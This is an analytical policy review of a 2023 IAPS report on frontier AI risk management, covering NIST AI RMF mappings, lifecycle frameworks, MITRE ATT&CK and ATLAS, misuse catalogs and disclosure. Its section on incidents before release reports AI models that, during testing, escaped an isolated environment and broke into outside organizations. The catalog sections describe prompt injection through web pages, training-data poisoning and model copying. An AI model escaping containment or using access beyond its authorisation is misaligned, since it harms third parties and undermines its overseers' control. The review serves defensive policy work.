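The matches touch 11 of the AI RMF's 19 categories: Govern 2, 4 and 5; Map 2 to 5; Measure 1 to 3; and Manage 3. They include 8 of the 18 subcategories in Map and 7 of the 22 in Measure, but only 5 of 19 in Govern and 1 of 13 in Manage. No commitment belongs specifically to data collection or training. IAPS drew attention to three gaps:

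- **Risk governance.** The companies did not commit to the processes, responsibilities and leadership that support a culture of risk management (Govern 1 to 3).
- **Review before deployment.** They promised to test models but did not say what results would stop a release (Manage 1 and 2).
- **Monitoring and incident response after deployment.** They made no full commitment to watch released models and deal with incidents (Manage 4).

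### Checking the analysis

The report's conclusions contradict the matches it lists in three places. IAPS describes Manage as absent, although its list includes Manage 3.2. It names Govern 2 as a gap, although the list includes Govern 2.1. IAPS correctly says in the main text that the commitments don't cover Map 1, but counts it as covered in footnote 104.

The first two errors arose because IAPS took its matches for testing and AI-generated content from NIST concept notes that linked those topics to subcategories. These included Govern 2.1, on documenting who is responsible for risk, and Manage 3.2, on monitoring pre-trained models that a developer builds on. Neither subject appears in the corresponding commitments as the White House published them. Without these two matches, the total falls to nine categories and the conclusions about Govern 2 and Manage hold.

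Read in full, the commitments also seem to cover a little of the training phase, which IAPS left empty. Under testing, the companies promised research on interpretability (understanding how models reach their decisions) and on making models harder to misuse. Some of that work would affect training, but IAPS assigned the whole commitment to evaluation. The "None" entry for protecting weights is also debatable, since Measure 2.7 concerns security. Changing it would not affect the count, because the testing commitment already relates to Measure 2.7.

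The commitments can address a category while leaving out most of its subcategories. In Measure 2, for example, they address only 3 of 13. Several commitments addressing the same subcategory also do not necessarily provide depth. Four of the seven address Govern 4.2, but that subcategory covers documenting and communicating risks, which would not contain a stolen model. Similarly, the seven subcategories matched to the testing commitment may all depend on the same tests. IAPS did not check whether the companies had several independent measures in each category, because the commitments were too brief and the field too young.

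A better check is to compare the matches with the 11 priority subcategories from the Berkeley guidance. The commitments match four of them: Govern 2.1 (a doubtful match), Govern 4.2, Map 5.1 and Measure 1.1. They don't match either of the two subcategories that constrain a developer most, which cover setting risk thresholds and making go/no-go decisions.

### How later rules address the gaps

Two documents from 2025 cover much of what the companies left out. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a safety and security chapter for the most advanced models. California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

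| Gap | EU Code of Practice | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | Assign responsibility for severe risks at all levels, provide resources and promote a healthy risk culture | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal governance; protect whistleblowers |
| Review before deployment | Set criteria for acceptable risk, and proceed with development, release or use only if the model meets them | Explain in the framework how risk assessments inform decisions to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company |
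| Monitoring and incident response | Monitor models after release and report serious incidents, with deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report | Explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and report them to the state, generally within 15 days |

The Code's text covers all three gaps, and its rule for go/no-go decisions is the stronger of the two. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce severe risks, and signing is one way to show that they comply. Developers that breach the Act can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

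SB 53 is binding in itself, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It closes the incident-reporting part of the third gap most firmly. For governance and deployment decisions, it mainly requires a large developer to publish its own rules and follow them, so a company with a lax threshold could comply. The Code also lets developers set their own criteria but requires them to justify those criteria.

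### Incidents before release

In July 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing internal cybersecurity testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had also paused another unreleased model after it escaped its isolated test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had hacked outside organizations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The models had mistaken real systems for part of a simulated exercise, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic did not discover it until late July. One of the three models was an internal research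 model, so the 2023 testing commitment, which applied to major public releases, would not have covered it.

Both companies had better monitoring for released models than for these tests. Anthropic ran the evaluations without the classifiers and monitoring that it normally uses to prevent misuse, though the models had received their usual safety training. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face incident as unsafe.

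The six phases have the same weakness. They include a safe test environment, but monitoring for anomalies comes after release. If the environment has a security flaw, nothing in the evaluation phase ensures that anyone will notice. Developers have a reason to switch off some safeguards during tests, because a filter that blocks hacking would hide how well the model can hack. A monitor that only alerts staff would interfere much less with the tests.

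The remedy is to make monitoring part of every phase in which a model can act, as IAPS already does with cybersecurity. Its general advice to plan logs and security alerts early in development supports this. OpenAI has since planned more monitoring and alerts for its research systems, along with tighter network controls.

The later rules partly cover this period. The Code requires risk to be acceptable for development and use as well as release, and SB 53 requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use. But SB 53 defines critical safety incidents mainly by death, injury, catastrophic harm or a model deceiving its developer, so a break-in during a test would probably not qualify if it hurt nobody.

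### Progress toward an agreed lifecycle and earlier safety work

The third recommendation was for the Frontier Model Forum or NIST to establish a detailed lifecycle framework with safety and security activities for each phase. Developers have since written their own safety frameworks, but these do not amount to an agreed lifecycle. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) found that the companies' frameworks often do not explain why the companies chose their thresholds or how test results translate into risk. International standards are more systematic but were not designed for frontier AI.

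The closest match so far is guidance on AI agents in Casper and Mindermann (2026), *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, and the Forum's Chris Meserole was on the steering committee. It has ten principles in three phases:

- **Design and development:** least privilege, traceable identity and auditability.
- **Testing and deployment:** validated deployment, adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability.
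- **Operation and monitoring:** runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight.

This partly meets the recommendation. It comes with technical practices drawn from industry, but it covers only agents, and none of the ten principles is about training data. It also places human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent in the last phase, although the 2026 incidents show that developers need both during testing. The guidance on training and evaluating agents from NIST and the US security agencies helps fill that gap.

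The fourth recommendation, for research on early-phase safety, has seen more progress. IAPS suggested three subjects: precise safety requirements, curation of training data, and basic research on safer systems. Data curation has advanced most clearly, through work at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Casper and Mindermann describe it as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a model once its weights are public, and they call for shared filters against weapons-related content. They still list specifying what a system should do as a research priority.

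Most leading developers filter their data in some way, according to Rathi and Radford, but their practices are harder to judge. O'Brien and colleagues found that, by 2025, none of the developers they reviewed had disclosed precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

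## Cataloging attacks on models and attacks that use them

The threat-based approach starts from a catalog of attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). A tactic is the attacker's goal, such as avoiding detection. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and a procedure is the detailed way a particular attacker carries out the technique. The developer looks for a defense against each technique and examines those that have none. The functional and lifecycle approaches start from the developer's own work instead, so a developer can complete every item and still leave an opening that an attacker would notice.

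Suppose the developer of a coding agent begins with three techniques:

| Tactic | Technique | Existing defense | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the training | Tamper with an outside supplier's dataset | Compare the data with a trusted copy | Matched |
| Get past the guardrails | Hide instructions in a web page that the agent will read | Filter users' messages | Gap: the filter never checks the page |
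| Copy the model | Train another model on its answers | Raise an alert when someone transfers a large file | Gap: no file leaves the company |

In the last two rows the developer has a working control, and the attack goes around it.

### A matrix instead of a chain

The best-known catalog is ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques and Common Knowledge), which the US nonprofit MITRE maintains. In 2023, IAPS said it had 14 tactics and over 300 techniques. MITRE compiles it mainly from public reports of real attacks and updates it twice a year. Because it records which techniques particular groups use, defenders can rehearse an attack by the group that worries them most. MITRE originally created it for such exercises.

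The part of ATT&CK that covers company networks had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The number of tactics rose after MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic. MITRE counts techniques against mobile devices and industrial control systems separately, and the three parts have 383 techniques in total, so the catalog has not shrunk since 2023.

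The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defense company Lockheed Martin, is simpler. It describes an attack as seven steps in a fixed order: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. In theory, an attacker must complete all seven, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attack. If a defender had an independent 30% chance of blocking each step, only about 8% of attacks (0.7⁷) would succeed. But real attackers skip steps, and one who needed only three would succeed 34% of the time.

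IAPS preferred ATT&CK for two reasons. Its tactics have no fixed order, and MITRE expects attackers to jump between them. The catalog is also detailed enough for defenders to match a technique to a specific defense, which is difficult with the kill chain's broad steps.

### Matching techniques to defenses

Matching is still hard. IAPS cites a 2020 survey by Basra and Kaushik of 325 large and medium-sized enterprises in the US, the UK and Australia, in which 81% used ATT&CK but only 57% found it helpful for finding gaps in their security tools. IAPS takes this to mean that the other 43% did not find it useful for that purpose. But if the 57% is a share of all respondents, the 43% includes the 19% that did not use ATT&CK, and about 70% of users found it helpful.

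The survey also suggests what went wrong. 45% of the organizations reported that their security products did not work well with ATT&CK, and 43% had difficulty matching recorded events to techniques. For example, a login at three in the morning could be either an attacker using a stolen password, which is a technique in ATT&CK, or an employee working late. One technique may also call for several controls, and one control may partly address dozens of techniques.

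MITRE has published mappings from ATT&CK to the controls in SP 800-53, and IAPS recommended similar mappings for AI. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) plans to expand its mappings and use AI to keep them current.

A good mapping, like a completed AI RMF table, shows that defenses exist, but not how well they work or whether they are independent. The catalogs also don't rank their techniques, because each technique's importance depends on the organization. IAPS therefore considered this approach less suitable for senior managers unless their staff ranked the techniques first.

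### Attacks on the model

IAPS proposed two catalogs for frontier AI. The first, "effect on model", would cover attempts to manipulate a model or make it behave in ways its developer tried to prevent. MITRE already had a catalog of attacks on AI systems, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). In October 2021, ATLAS contained 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK, and 30 techniques (MITRE, 2021).

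IAPS thought this structure was too close to network intrusion. A spy who breaks into a company's network may spend a long time gaining access, hiding and extending that access. Many attacks on language models in 2023 needed only the access that any customer had. IAPS therefore suggested reorganizing the tactics in terms familiar to AI developers, with additions such as these:

- **Compromise the training pipeline.** The attacker alters outside datasets, feeds malicious input to a system that learns from its users, or interferes with other software used in training.
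- **Bypass guardrails.** The attacker gets the model to do something that its safeguards should prevent.

ATLAS already listed training data poisoning, but under Persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold in a system. The Twitter users who corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay arguably never needed a foothold. IAPS also suggested renaming Exfiltration "Model Theft" or "Model Replication", since an attacker can copy a model without removing data from the company's network.

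IAPS warned that attacks on AI might become more complex, and AI agents have made its criticism of ATLAS less convincing. An agent may have passwords, stored data and access to other software, so someone who takes control of it can behave much more like a network intruder. 三村 (2026) reported in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* that MITRE has added AI techniques to ATT&CK itself, including prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model reads) and data theft through AI agents.

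The kill chain's idea of breaking an attack at one point also becomes useful again with agents. Meserole (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that three properties together put private data at risk: access to that data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. For higher-risk uses, a company can make sure no agent has all three at once, though this makes agents somewhat less useful.

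### What has become of ATLAS

The fifth recommendation was to restructure and expand ATLAS, and the expansion has gone well. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 15 tactics and 66 techniques that autumn. By November 2025, ATLAS had 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*.

ATLAS has grown further since then. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit one collaborative project, which began in 2024, with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. Some of these were probably in the November count. MITRE now releases updates monthly and has started publishing rapid reports on new incidents. Users can filter techniques by maturity, meaning the strength of the evidence behind their use, as a starting point for setting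 priorities.

However, MITRE has kept the ATT&CK model, perhaps partly because of the project's membership. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organizations, many of them banks and security companies, and only Microsoft also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Companies that protect networks have less reason to want a catalog arranged for AI developers.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft from November 2026, has a structure closer to the one IAPS wanted. It arranges attacks by type of machine learning, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It is meant to provide a common language for later standards and guides.

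Cisco has a competing catalog with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques, 112 sub-techniques and 25 categories of harmful content. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) compares existing frameworks on seven criteria and gives only Cisco's full marks on all seven. It marks ATLAS as not covering systems with multiple agents or tools, although MITRE had added techniques for attacking agents that autumn. Developers now have much more material than in 2023, but they have to translate between several vocabularies.

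### Attacks that use the model

The second catalog, "effect on world", would cover harm that people do to others with a model. In 2023, the closest match in ATLAS was a single technique, "System Misuse for External Effect". IAPS found this insufficiently detailed because it did not distinguish between risks such as disinformation and biological weapons, which require developers to work with different outside experts.

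IAPS suggested building the tactics around dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, influence campaigns or weapons research. Each tactic would include more detailed techniques, based on real incidents and on what research suggests is possible. The catalog would also cover tools that people build with models, including agents. With a common vocabulary, developers could compare their risk assessments, and the rest of society could prepare.

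Existing catalogs already provide much of what is needed to catalog cyberattacks that use AI. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) sorts ATT&CK's entries into the seven steps of the kill chain and rates AI's effect on each step, from no demonstrated effect to large-scale use. It found some real-world use at every step, but large-scale effects only at the last, when attackers steal data or do other damage. Poor reporting may partly explain the difference, because most public accounts describe the final damage and not how AI contributed at earlier steps. The paper also found large-scale effects in attacks on people, such as phishing and voice fraud.

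The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has since responded to many intrusions, including at federal agencies and critical infrastructure, in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of their work. According to CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), these tools increase the speed and scale of attacks without changing the attackers' tactics, techniques, and procedures. If so, a new catalog of AI-enabled cyberattacks would largely repeat ATT&CK. It could also miss the main change, which is the increase in speed and scale. A security team that can investigate ten alerts a day will not cope with a thousand, even though it has a defense in place.

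There has been partial progress in this area on the sixth recommendation, which calls for a common taxonomy of misuse. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), Forum members' frameworks generally share two warning thresholds. A model reaches one if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can complete an attack without human help.

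The thresholds still differ in detail. Amazon's concerns help for a moderately skilled attacker, while one of Meta's is the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies must judge for themselves what counts as "significant" help. Agreement on when to worry about cyberattacks is useful, but it is still far from a shared catalog of techniques for every kind of misuse.

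### The bioweapons forecast

The case for cataloging misuse beyond cyberattacks rests partly on Dario Amodei's 2023 forecast that models might help people develop bioweapons within three years. That period ended in 2026, and the evidence on whether the forecast came true is mixed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly change whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is better evidence of how much models help in practice than a written test of a model's knowledge. But a trial of this size could miss a modest effect, and this one did not include trained scientists. It also used models from mid-2025, about a year before the forecast period ended.

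Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) gives the forecast stronger support. Anthropic treated the model as having reached its threshold for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons; a higher threshold covers novel ones. The decision shows that a leading developer took the danger seriously enough to apply its own threshold, but not that anyone could build a weapon with the model's help. Amodei runs Anthropic, so the forecast and this support for it come from the same company.

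The forecast was therefore a reasonable basis for precautions. Neither source settles whether current models give an attacker enough practical help to succeed.

### Who should see the catalogs

A detailed catalog of misuse could help someone misuse a model. IAPS warned that publication might help attackers more than defenders if weaknesses in AI models are easy to exploit but hard to fix, or if attacks that use models are easier to carry out than to counter. It advised the catalogs' owners to consider delaying publication until a fix is available, or sharing the catalogs only with those responsible for dealing with the problem, for example through the Frontier Model Forum.

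Delaying disclosure works well for ordinary software because the maker can usually release a patch. A general weakness in language models may never get a patch, so a temporary restriction could become permanent. Secrecy also prevents hospitals and water utilities outside the private group from preparing for a new technique, and prevents outside researchers from correcting mistakes in the catalog.

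The Forum has since created something close to what IAPS proposed. All six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have joined a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and concerning capabilities specific to the most advanced models. Meserole called for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies give to the government.

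Private sharing among these companies cannot reach every developer whose models matter, such as Moonshot, which is not a member. Members also exchange warnings rather than maintain a catalog, so an outsider may have no systematic way to look for gaps.

MITRE is much more open. Anyone can read ATLAS and propose additions, and Cunningham and Dotter describe plans to release code that lets organizations rehearse attacks on their own chatbots. AI companies also publish some of what they learn from misuse. Davison (2026) reports in *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* that Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 to see how well existing security frameworks held up.

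How much to publish should depend on the detail involved and the type of harm. Broad categories and warning thresholds are of little use to an attacker compared with step-by-step procedures, which could help a great deal. Publishing is easiest to justify for cyberattack techniques that criminals already use and defenders can block. IAPS's warning applies most strongly to biological weapons, because a countermeasure could take years to develop.

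### Essential services and harm without an attacker

Even a complete catalog of attacks would miss unintended harm. IAPS gives the examples of mass unemployment, the spread of misinformation, and failures of infrastructure that isn't robust enough. IAPS does count autonomous AI systems as possible attackers, so a developer could check its defenses against its own agents. That check would have been useful before the 2026 test incidents, which had no human attacker.

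The seventh recommendation moves from individual attacks to the services they could disrupt. CISA has used a list of 55 National Critical Functions, such as supplying water and distributing electricity, whose loss would severely damage the country's security, economy or public health. IAPS wanted CISA to set up a way to assess and monitor the effects of frontier AI on the ten most vulnerable functions, though elsewhere the report suggests fewer than ten. The work would cover both failures of AI systems that these services use and attacks by people using AI.

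IAPS suggested following the example of a RAND study of climate change, which examined 27 of the functions. The study found that public safety and water supply faced the greatest risk, and that a failure in electricity distribution was the most likely to disrupt other services. RAND looked as far ahead as 2100, but for AI, IAPS proposed looking only 5 to 10 years ahead, with updates every one or two years. It also wanted estimates of the risk remaining after countermeasures.

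Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, show why such an assessment would need more than a list of attacks. In their example, an electricity operator uses an AI assistant that draws on technical manuals and other documents. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe action. A tired operator accepts the recommendation, and other automated tools reuse the false information. A catalog of techniques would identify the corrupted data, but not how the error spread or why people failed to stop it.

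Thapa and colleagues instead trace how a failure enters a system, spreads between systems, weakens human control and strains the organization's ability to respond. The method can also reveal shared causes of failure. If several utilities rely on the same model, one faulty update could affect all of them, whether or not anyone tampered with it.

In its alert on AI-enabled attacks, CISA urges organizations to use defense-in-depth and gives general advice on securing networks. The alert does not assess particular functions, so it is not the assessment that IAPS recommended. It is unclear from the alert whether CISA has carried out that assessment or still organizes its work around the National Critical Functions.
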